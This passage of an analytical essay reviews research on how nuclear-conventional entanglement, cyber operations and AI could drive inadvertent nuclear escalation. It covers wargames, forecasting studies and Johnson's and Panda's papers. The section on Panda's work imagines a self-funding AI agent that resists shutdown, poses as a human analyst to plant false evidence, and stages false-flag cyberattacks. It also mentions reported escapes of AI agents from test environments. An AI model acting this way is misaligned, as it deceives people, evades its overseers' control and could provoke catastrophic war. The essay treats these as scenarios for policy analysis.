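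Wu had earlier been more worried about escalation. The Belfer Center's *Sino-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation*, written for an earlier seminar at Harvard, lists three factors that he thought could drive it: the vulnerability of China's nuclear forces, the unplanned mixing of its nuclear and conventional weapons, and the fog of war. He worked through two imagined cases, a missile campaign and a submarine war. He wanted the United States to acknowledge that it was vulnerable to Chinese retaliation and to limit its strategic capabilities. He thought China could separate its nuclear missiles from its conventional ones and state that it would regard a conventional attack on its nuclear weapons as a nuclear attack. Kroenig and Massa quote a 2016 paper of his as an example of the use-or-lose argument they reject.

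Wu's later judgement matters because he had taken the danger seriously, and it fits Zhao and Li's view that foreign experts somewhat overstate the risk in China's case. But it covers only China and the United States, and the three mechanisms he names do not include misinterpreted warning. His condition also sets him apart from Kroenig and Massa, who see little need for the United States to hold back. Acton could accept most of Wu's conclusion and reply that governments will restrain themselves only if they know why they should.

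### Command systems as the main danger

In *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making*, an October 2021 study for US Strategic Command, Bahney and Péczeli accept Kroenig and Massa's point that the major powers have used dual-capable weapons for decades without nuclear escalation. The two are researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. They also worry little about bases shared by nuclear and conventional forces. If NATO struck a mainly conventional Russian base, they write, Russia would probably understand that a full-scale strategic attack was not coming, though the accidental destruction of nuclear weapons there could still be seriously escalatory.

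They see the main danger in threats to dual-use command, warning and surveillance systems, which are tempting targets early in a crisis. A cyberattack or satellite jamming may kill nobody, be reversible and go unnoticed by the public. Such an attack shows a willingness to take risks and gives the attacker a military advantage if fighting begins. Military planners may not foresee the effect on nuclear forces, and civilian leaders may not understand it. If the victim then reacts harshly, the attacker may mistake this response to its own attack for new hostility.

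Bahney and Péczeli also describe rapid change in China, which was building many more missile silos and moving towards a posture of launching on warning. That posture would make it depend on the kind of early-warning system that Kroenig and Massa said it lacked. This shift weakens one reason for expecting Chinese leaders to wait.

Their remedies resemble Acton's. They propose risk-reduction teams within each country's military staff, with the right to object to plans or suggest alternatives. They also suggest early-warning satellites with sensors too coarse to be much use in a conventional battle, which would give an enemy less reason to attack them. The study supports Acton's emphasis on C3I, but it is not independent evidence, because it relies heavily on his work and reports no test of its own.

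### A wargame about hacking nuclear command

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, did run a test. They recruited 580 players in 115 teams, at sites that included American universities and military colleges as well as locations in Norway, Thailand and Argentina. Each team acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear-armed country facing an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour took over a disputed region. In the second, it invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and was considering using them first.

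The researchers randomly gave some teams a cyber weapon that would probably cut the enemy off from its nuclear forces for an unknown length of time. They told a second group that the enemy had such a weapon. A third group both had the weapon and faced it, and a fourth did neither. If vulnerability makes leaders fire first, the teams that faced the weapon without having one should have been the most likely to do so.

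| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon only | 41% | 21% |
| Cyber weapon and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9% of teams did (ten at most), and all of them had the cyber weapon. Among players whose teams were vulnerable but lacked the cyber weapon, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said the vulnerability had made them more restrained about using nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their own weapons would work.

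This is good evidence for Kroenig and Massa's view of use-or-lose pressure, at least among these players. But other results are closer to Acton's concerns. In the second scenario, 82% of teams with only the cyber weapon used it, as did 92% of those that were also vulnerable. More than 30% of teams without the weapon still included such an attack in their plans. Many players thought hacking nuclear command was less escalatory than other options, and some combined it with air strikes on the enemy's nuclear forces. Some vulnerable teams tried to protect their ability to retaliate by automating launches or delegating them to lower commanders. One told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if the enemy had attacked only its nuclear command system.

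The game did not test misinterpreted warning. The cyber weapon was aimed openly at nuclear command, so players did not have to work out whether an attack on a dual-use asset had a conventional purpose. The vulnerable teams learned of a weakness but never lost a satellite or a radar, and no opposing team responded to their moves. Only 16% of players described themselves as nuclear experts. The researchers deliberately made the cyber weapon unrealistically powerful to see whether it would matter even in an extreme case.

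In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026), Schneider argues that a network's design affects which danger is greatest. She expects inadvertent escalation to be most likely when nuclear and conventional systems share a few large hubs. Separating the systems would reduce that risk, but if each still depended on a few hubs, an attacker would know exactly what it was hitting and might be more tempted to strike deliberately. These are hypotheses drawn from network theory, but they give another reason to doubt that full disentanglement would be safe.

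### What the forecasts measure

Forecasters have also tried to estimate the probability of nuclear escalation. In an essay for the forecasting site Metaculus, Acton recalled being sceptical of estimates of the likelihood of nuclear use during the war in Ukraine. He did not object to forecasting in general, and his background in quantum theory had made him comfortable with probabilities.

He later helped run a study of the problem, the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), in which 36 experts attended workshops on crises with North Korea, Russia and China. Each scenario began with 25 deaths in 2029. Participants estimated the chance that the crisis would move from one threshold to the next. The thresholds were, in order, 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert, regional nuclear use, American nuclear use and a nuclear attack on a US state.

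For one China scenario, participants' estimates of the chance of reaching the last threshold, all-out nuclear war, spanned twenty orders of magnitude. If the crisis happened once a second, one participant's figures implied a wait of eleven seconds for such a war, and another's implied a wait of more than 2,000 times the age of the universe. The Carnegie Endowment study attributes this spread mainly to disagreement about how escalation works, which makes it hard to defend any confident figure, high or low.

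There was more agreement about alerts. On average, the estimates implied that if an adversary alerted its nuclear forces, there was a 40 to 45% chance it would do so before 100 people had died. That supports Acton's interest in the early steps of a crisis, but the study cannot show how much entanglement contributes, because its thresholds record events but not their causes. For example, an alert ordered because a radar had been destroyed counts the same as one ordered as a bluff.

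Hu, Kamel and Story's *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), a project involving the Open Nuclear Network, reports that twenty experts and forecasters put the chance of a nuclear exchange between the two countries before 2030 at 1.3%. Unlike the Carnegie estimates, this figure takes into account the chance that no crisis happens at all. Acton's claim is about what would happen once a war had begun, and in 2018 he and colleagues called such a war unlikely, though "not unimaginable".

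The model that Hu and colleagues built around this figure has only one route to nuclear war, the deployment of American nuclear weapons in the Indo-Pacific. The risk is 3.4% with such a deployment and 1.1% without it. A war over Taiwan raises the risk only by making deployment more likely, so even a successful Chinese takeover brings it to 2.0%. Strikes on satellites or radars during that war do not change the risk. Hu and colleagues say the model leaves out cyber operations and early-warning failures, both central to Acton's argument, and that these could interact with the route they studied or even override it.

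## How writers on AI and other new technologies use the idea

Acton based his 2018 argument on anti-satellite weapons, cyber weapons and precise conventional missiles, not AI. Other writers have made most of the connections between entanglement and AI, and some of them started from different theories.

In a passage about surveillance in their July 2026 paper, Acton and Panda call China the closest competitor to the United States in AI. They write that China's use of advanced AI in surveillance might threaten American nuclear forces, or at least appear to, and they single out missile submarines, which depend on staying hidden. Elsewhere they write that new technology may threaten American command and control even more than the nuclear forces themselves, but they do not mention AI there.

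In his older argument, Acton treated crisis instability as mainly a Chinese and Russian problem. The passage on submarines matters here because, if Chinese AI made American leaders doubt that their submarines would survive, the United States could face the same use-or-lose pressure. Acton and Panda do not draw this conclusion. They list AI surveillance among several uncertainties facing American planners and point out that such uncertainty is as old as nuclear weapons.

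### James Johnson's two articles

James Johnson, a scholar of international relations based in Britain, draws the clearest link between entanglement and AI. Johnson (2021), in *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, revisits a late-1950s fear that a small nuclear power might deliberately start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Sceptics replied that such a state would gain little and would face destruction if discovered. Johnson argues that the risk of destruction might not deter terrorists, and that AI and cyber tools could give them an easier way to cause a catastrophe than building a bomb.

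Acton had revived the idea of catalytic war a year earlier, but he expected the third party to cause it by mistake, whereas Johnson focuses on groups that act on purpose. Johnson concedes that an attack on nuclear command would require detailed knowledge of the target's networks, backups and procedures, which most groups lack. He expects AI to lower this barrier, mainly by making it easier to distort the information that leaders rely on. In 2016, for example, a fake news story that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons led Pakistan's defence minister to remind Israel publicly that Pakistan had them too.

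Johnson cites Acton's 2018 article for two points. The first, that mixing conventional and nuclear command systems could increase the pressure to escalate once a conventional war has begun, is close to what Acton wrote. Johnson changes the second, the damage-limitation window. He says a false alarm in a country ready to launch its missiles on warning could shorten the time available for attacking the enemy's nuclear forces, whereas Acton's version does not require a false alarm.

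Johnson illustrates his argument with invented scenarios. One appears in *Artificial intelligence, autonomy, and the risk of catalytic nuclear war*, the Modern War Institute's shorter version of the article. During a crisis, someone floods social media with false satellite images and location data that seem to show one country moving its mobile nuclear missiles. The rival government cannot tell whether the evidence is real, and its generals press it to strike first. Johnson accepts that the story could end differently, because analysts might expose the fakes or the two governments might talk privately. The scenarios show how a catalytic war could start, but not how likely one is.

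Johnson's second article, *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (2021), is closer to Acton's subject but draws on him less. It takes its framework from Posen, who named three causes of inadvertent escalation: offensive military plans, the confusion of war, and the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures make another feel less safe. Only the notes cite Acton, for his work on dual-capable missiles, cyber operations and Russian views of conventional weapons, and as editor of the 2017 volume. Johnson reaches much the same concern about command systems without citing *Escalation Through Entanglement* or using Acton's three mechanisms.

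Critics of Acton's idea nevertheless treat Johnson's work as part of the same literature. Kroenig and Massa's Atlantic Council paper lists his article on catalytic war beside the Russian chapter of Acton's volume.

### Finding and attacking command systems

AI could improve the weapons that already worried Acton. Johnson expects it to make conventional missiles more accurate and to help find submarines and mobile launchers. AI might also help attackers disable nuclear command networks. Johnson thinks an attack on nuclear command could create use-or-lose pressure whether it is deliberate or happens by mistake during a limited conventional strike. The mistaken attack resembles Acton's incidental attack.

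Fear of military AI may spread faster than the technology itself. Johnson reports that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, often because they rely on outdated or inaccurate projections. Some worry that it could overwhelm China's air defences and leave commanders too little time to respond. Johnson compares this with the "missile gap" of the early Cold War, when Americans greatly overestimated the Soviet arsenal. He argues that the risk of inadvertent escalation depends less on whether an attack on nuclear forces would work than on whether the other side thinks it would.

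Acton similarly said that damage limitation need not work to influence a president. Acton and Panda note that the technological changes threatening American command systems may also improve American missile defences and attacks on enemy nuclear forces. If AI made damage limitation look more achievable, an American president would have more to lose when an enemy began destroying early-warning satellites, and so a stronger reason to act quickly.

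None of this explains why a leader who fears being disarmed would fire first, which is the question Kroenig and Massa raise. Better targeting might frighten a government without making a nuclear strike any more sensible, though the government could still put its forces on alert and move its missiles.

### Warning and advice from machines

AI could also change how leaders interpret an attack. American early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible missile launches, according to Agahi's commentary for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026). The United States is modernising its nuclear command system, so it has to decide how much AI to add.

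Johnson worries about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgement without understanding its limits. Operators who trust a warning system too much may fail to recognise a false alarm or a real attack. By one public estimate, staff at the North American air-defence command also have less than three minutes to assess the first signs of an attack.

More data can make the problem worse. The US Navy has complained that its existing sensors overwhelm it with data, and Johnson argues that the more information people receive in a crisis, the more likely they are to see a pattern in unrelated events. This could lead to a misinterpreted warning. Suppose Russia disables an American satellite to help its conventional missiles get through, and a few hours later moves some mobile nuclear missiles to protect them. Software trained to look for preparations for a nuclear attack might link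 the two events and give the US president a confident assessment that Russia was preparing one, even though each event had a separate explanation.

Johnson bases this concern on research into human judgement and on the history of false alarms, not on tests of AI warning systems. Others start from nuclear deterrence and reach similar conclusions. Zatsepina (2026), in an article about Russia, argues that AI adds speed, opacity and algorithmic bias to nuclear decisions, and that this could increase the risk of inadvertent escalation between countries that already understand deterrence differently. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, two of Acton's colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in November 2025 that AI could lead to riskier nuclear postures and dangerously short response times even if it never undermined deterrence.

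Shorter response times matter most once missiles are in the air, when a faster AI system could either save leaders time or encourage them to act sooner. Leaders have longer to decide after the loss of a satellite, so an AI system would then do more harm by giving them false confidence than by hurrying them.

### AI systems that serve both kinds of war

A military may come to use the same AI systems for conventional and nuclear operations. In his Modern War Institute article, Johnson describes nuclear systems that also support conventional forces and that increasingly rely on machine learning and large amounts of data. These systems are so closely connected that errors can spread in unexpected ways. Because nuclear command has many backups, he worries less about a single malfunction than about several failures at once, with a fault in one system setting off alarms in others.

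Johnson also borrows an argument from Jacquelyn Schneider, who led the wargame on hacking nuclear command. Schneider argues that when a military relies heavily on some resource to fight, its enemy has a reason to attack that resource early, and the military has a reason to strike before losing it. Johnson applies this argument to digital technology in general, including AI.

By Acton's argument, an AI system shared between conventional and nuclear missions would be a new kind of dual-use asset. If the same software analysed satellite data for conventional targeting and for nuclear warning, an enemy could have reason to corrupt it solely to disrupt the targeting. The victim might then lose confidence in its nuclear warning without knowing how long the data had been wrong. Copying software is cheaper than launching another satellite, however, so a government might find this form of entanglement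 easier to undo, though the sensors supplying the data would probably still be shared.

In 2021 Johnson wrote that no country had yet integrated AI into nuclear targeting, command or launch systems, and he saw a brief opportunity to agree on rules. In 2026 a speaker on a Lawfare podcast described growing use of AI across the wider nuclear system, including to identify threats and support decisions.

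### An AI system as the third party

Johnson assumes that people are behind a catalytic war. In *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, Panda (2026) mentions Johnson's earlier article and its focus on humans, and asks what would happen if the third party that sets off the war were an AI system. Panda, Acton's frequent co-author, published the idea in his newsletter in September under the subtitle "Humor me for a second".

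Panda's third party is an AI agent that earns enough money to pay for its own computing and keeps running without human help. It would be hard to shut down because it would not depend on a known set of computers owned by one company. He thinks the first plausible example is probably getting closer, and points to incidents in summer 2026 in which AI agents broke out of test environments.

The agent might break into sensitive networks while pursuing an unrelated goal, such as getting more computing power, and two governments already in a crisis might blame each other for the intrusion. The agent would not need access to nuclear weapons or any wish to start a war. Panda also imagines an agent that poses as a human analyst and builds a record of accurate reporting on one country's missiles. During a crisis, it publishes invented evidence that the country has moved nuclear warheads to a forward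 base. A rival country's intelligence service believes the report because the source has always been right, and the rival raises its own readiness.

Panda also describes a stranger case, in which two nuclear powers are trying to regulate advanced AI and the computing it needs. An AI agent that depends on that computing might see a crisis between them as useful and stage a cyberattack on one that appears to come from the other. Even if investigators discovered that an AI was responsible, a frightened government might conclude that its enemy controlled the AI.

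Of Panda's examples, the break-in is the closest to Acton's work. An AI agent could cause the same confusion as the teenage hackers of 1998. If it damaged a dual-use network while looking for computing power, the effect would be like that of an incidental attack, except that no government would have ordered it. Several of the other examples, such as paying a militia to start fighting on a disputed border, could happen without any entanglement between nuclear and conventional forces.

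Panda presents these cases as possibilities and says readers can debate how plausible each one is. The fake analyst, for instance, would be less likely to succeed if the targeted government used equally capable AI to check the evidence.

### The case that AI could help

AI might also prevent some of the mistakes that worry Acton. Agahi writes that it could improve how warning systems process, verify and present information. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) argues that AI could improve early warning and make second-strike forces more resilient if properly implemented. A state more confident that its weapons would survive an attack would feel less pressure to use them before they could be destroyed.

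Johnson himself takes this possibility seriously. AI might distinguish a research rocket from a long-range missile with a similar radar signature, the problem Russian operators faced in 1995. It could be especially valuable to countries without the satellites and radars that Russia and the United States have. Better warning might make China more confident about what American forces nearby were doing, and perhaps help it tell a nuclear attack from a conventional one.

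These benefits apply mainly to errors about what has happened. In Acton's satellite example, American leaders know that Russia has disabled the satellite, but not why. A better sensor would confirm the attack without revealing the motive. AI could help with motives only indirectly, by finding other evidence of Russia's plans or by reminding officials that the attack could have a conventional military purpose.

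In *AI in the nuclear fight?*, the defence analyst Robert Peters (2026) argues that AI could help governments understand how a conflict might escalate, though he insists that they must never let a computer decide to use nuclear weapons. An AI system that helped planners find the nuclear role of a proposed target before anyone ordered a strike would serve Acton's aim of making commanders aware of how an enemy could misread an attack.

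Herbert Lin, a Stanford specialist in cyber policy, also sees benefits in less dramatic uses of AI. His 2025 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, *Artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons*, mentions using it for planning and for predicting when equipment needs maintenance. He wants governments to use AI to strengthen human oversight and to put avoiding catastrophe ahead of efficiency.

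New technology may also change military behaviour less than its capabilities suggest. Johnson points out that armed forces fit new tools into organisations with established habits and rules. These may slow the spread of AI through nuclear command, but they do less to limit fear of an enemy's AI, because a state can fear systems that its enemy has not deployed.

Talmadge goes further in her 2019 article *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks*. Using evidence from the Cold War, she argues that technology often matters less than the political and strategic aims behind it. States adopt weapons to carry out strategies they have already chosen, so the strategy may contribute more to escalation than the weapon does.

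AI could make the damage-limitation window more dangerous, for example, but the window exists only because the United States wants to be able to limit the damage from a nuclear war. Acton and Panda trace that aim largely to the need to convince allies that Washington would defend them. They expect a debate about whether to abandon damage limitation altogether if the alliances collapsed. Abandoning it would remove the window however the technology developed, although misinterpreted warning would remain.

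### The promise to keep humans in charge

In November 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that AI should never replace human judgement in decisions to use nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, sees the agreement as evidence of a growing international consensus, which he supports.

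The promise does little about entanglement. If China disabled an American early-warning satellite and the war escalated as Acton fears, people would make every decision, so both governments could keep the promise and still end up in a nuclear war. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that nuclear use will always depend on political and military decisions. That is a reason to worry less about machines launching missiles, but the escalation Acton describes happens through those same decisions.

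The promise does rule out one dangerous response to use-or-lose pressure, the automated retaliation that some teams in Schneider's wargame planned. Johnson thinks automation might appeal to authoritarian governments that want few people involved in nuclear operations, and he gives China as an example. But the promise covers only two countries and does not stop leaders from delegating launch authority to human commanders.

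The agreement also leaves open how much AI may shape a decision before a person makes it. Johnson, in a passage quoted by the Arms Control Association, describes delegation to machines as "a continuum" from human judgement to full autonomy. A president who has three minutes and a single machine-generated assessment is still formally in charge. Pranay Vaddi proposed arms-control measures with Acton in 2021 and later worked on the subject at the White House. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, he discusses the agreement as only a starting point, and the conversation turns to whether better data and decision support would reduce nuclear risk or simply make escalation faster.

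Johnson proposes an international ban on attacks against nuclear command systems, which would address the problem more directly. Governments would have to decide whether the ban covered dual-use satellites and radars, the assets their armed forces most want to attack in a conventional war. Johnson acknowledges that a ban would also do little to stop terrorists or hackers. Lin warns that states would find it hard to verify agreements restricting AI, and recommends limits that each country imposes on itself. Acton's proposal to leave decisions about cyber operations against nuclear systems to the president is one such limit, and it could also cover operations that use AI.
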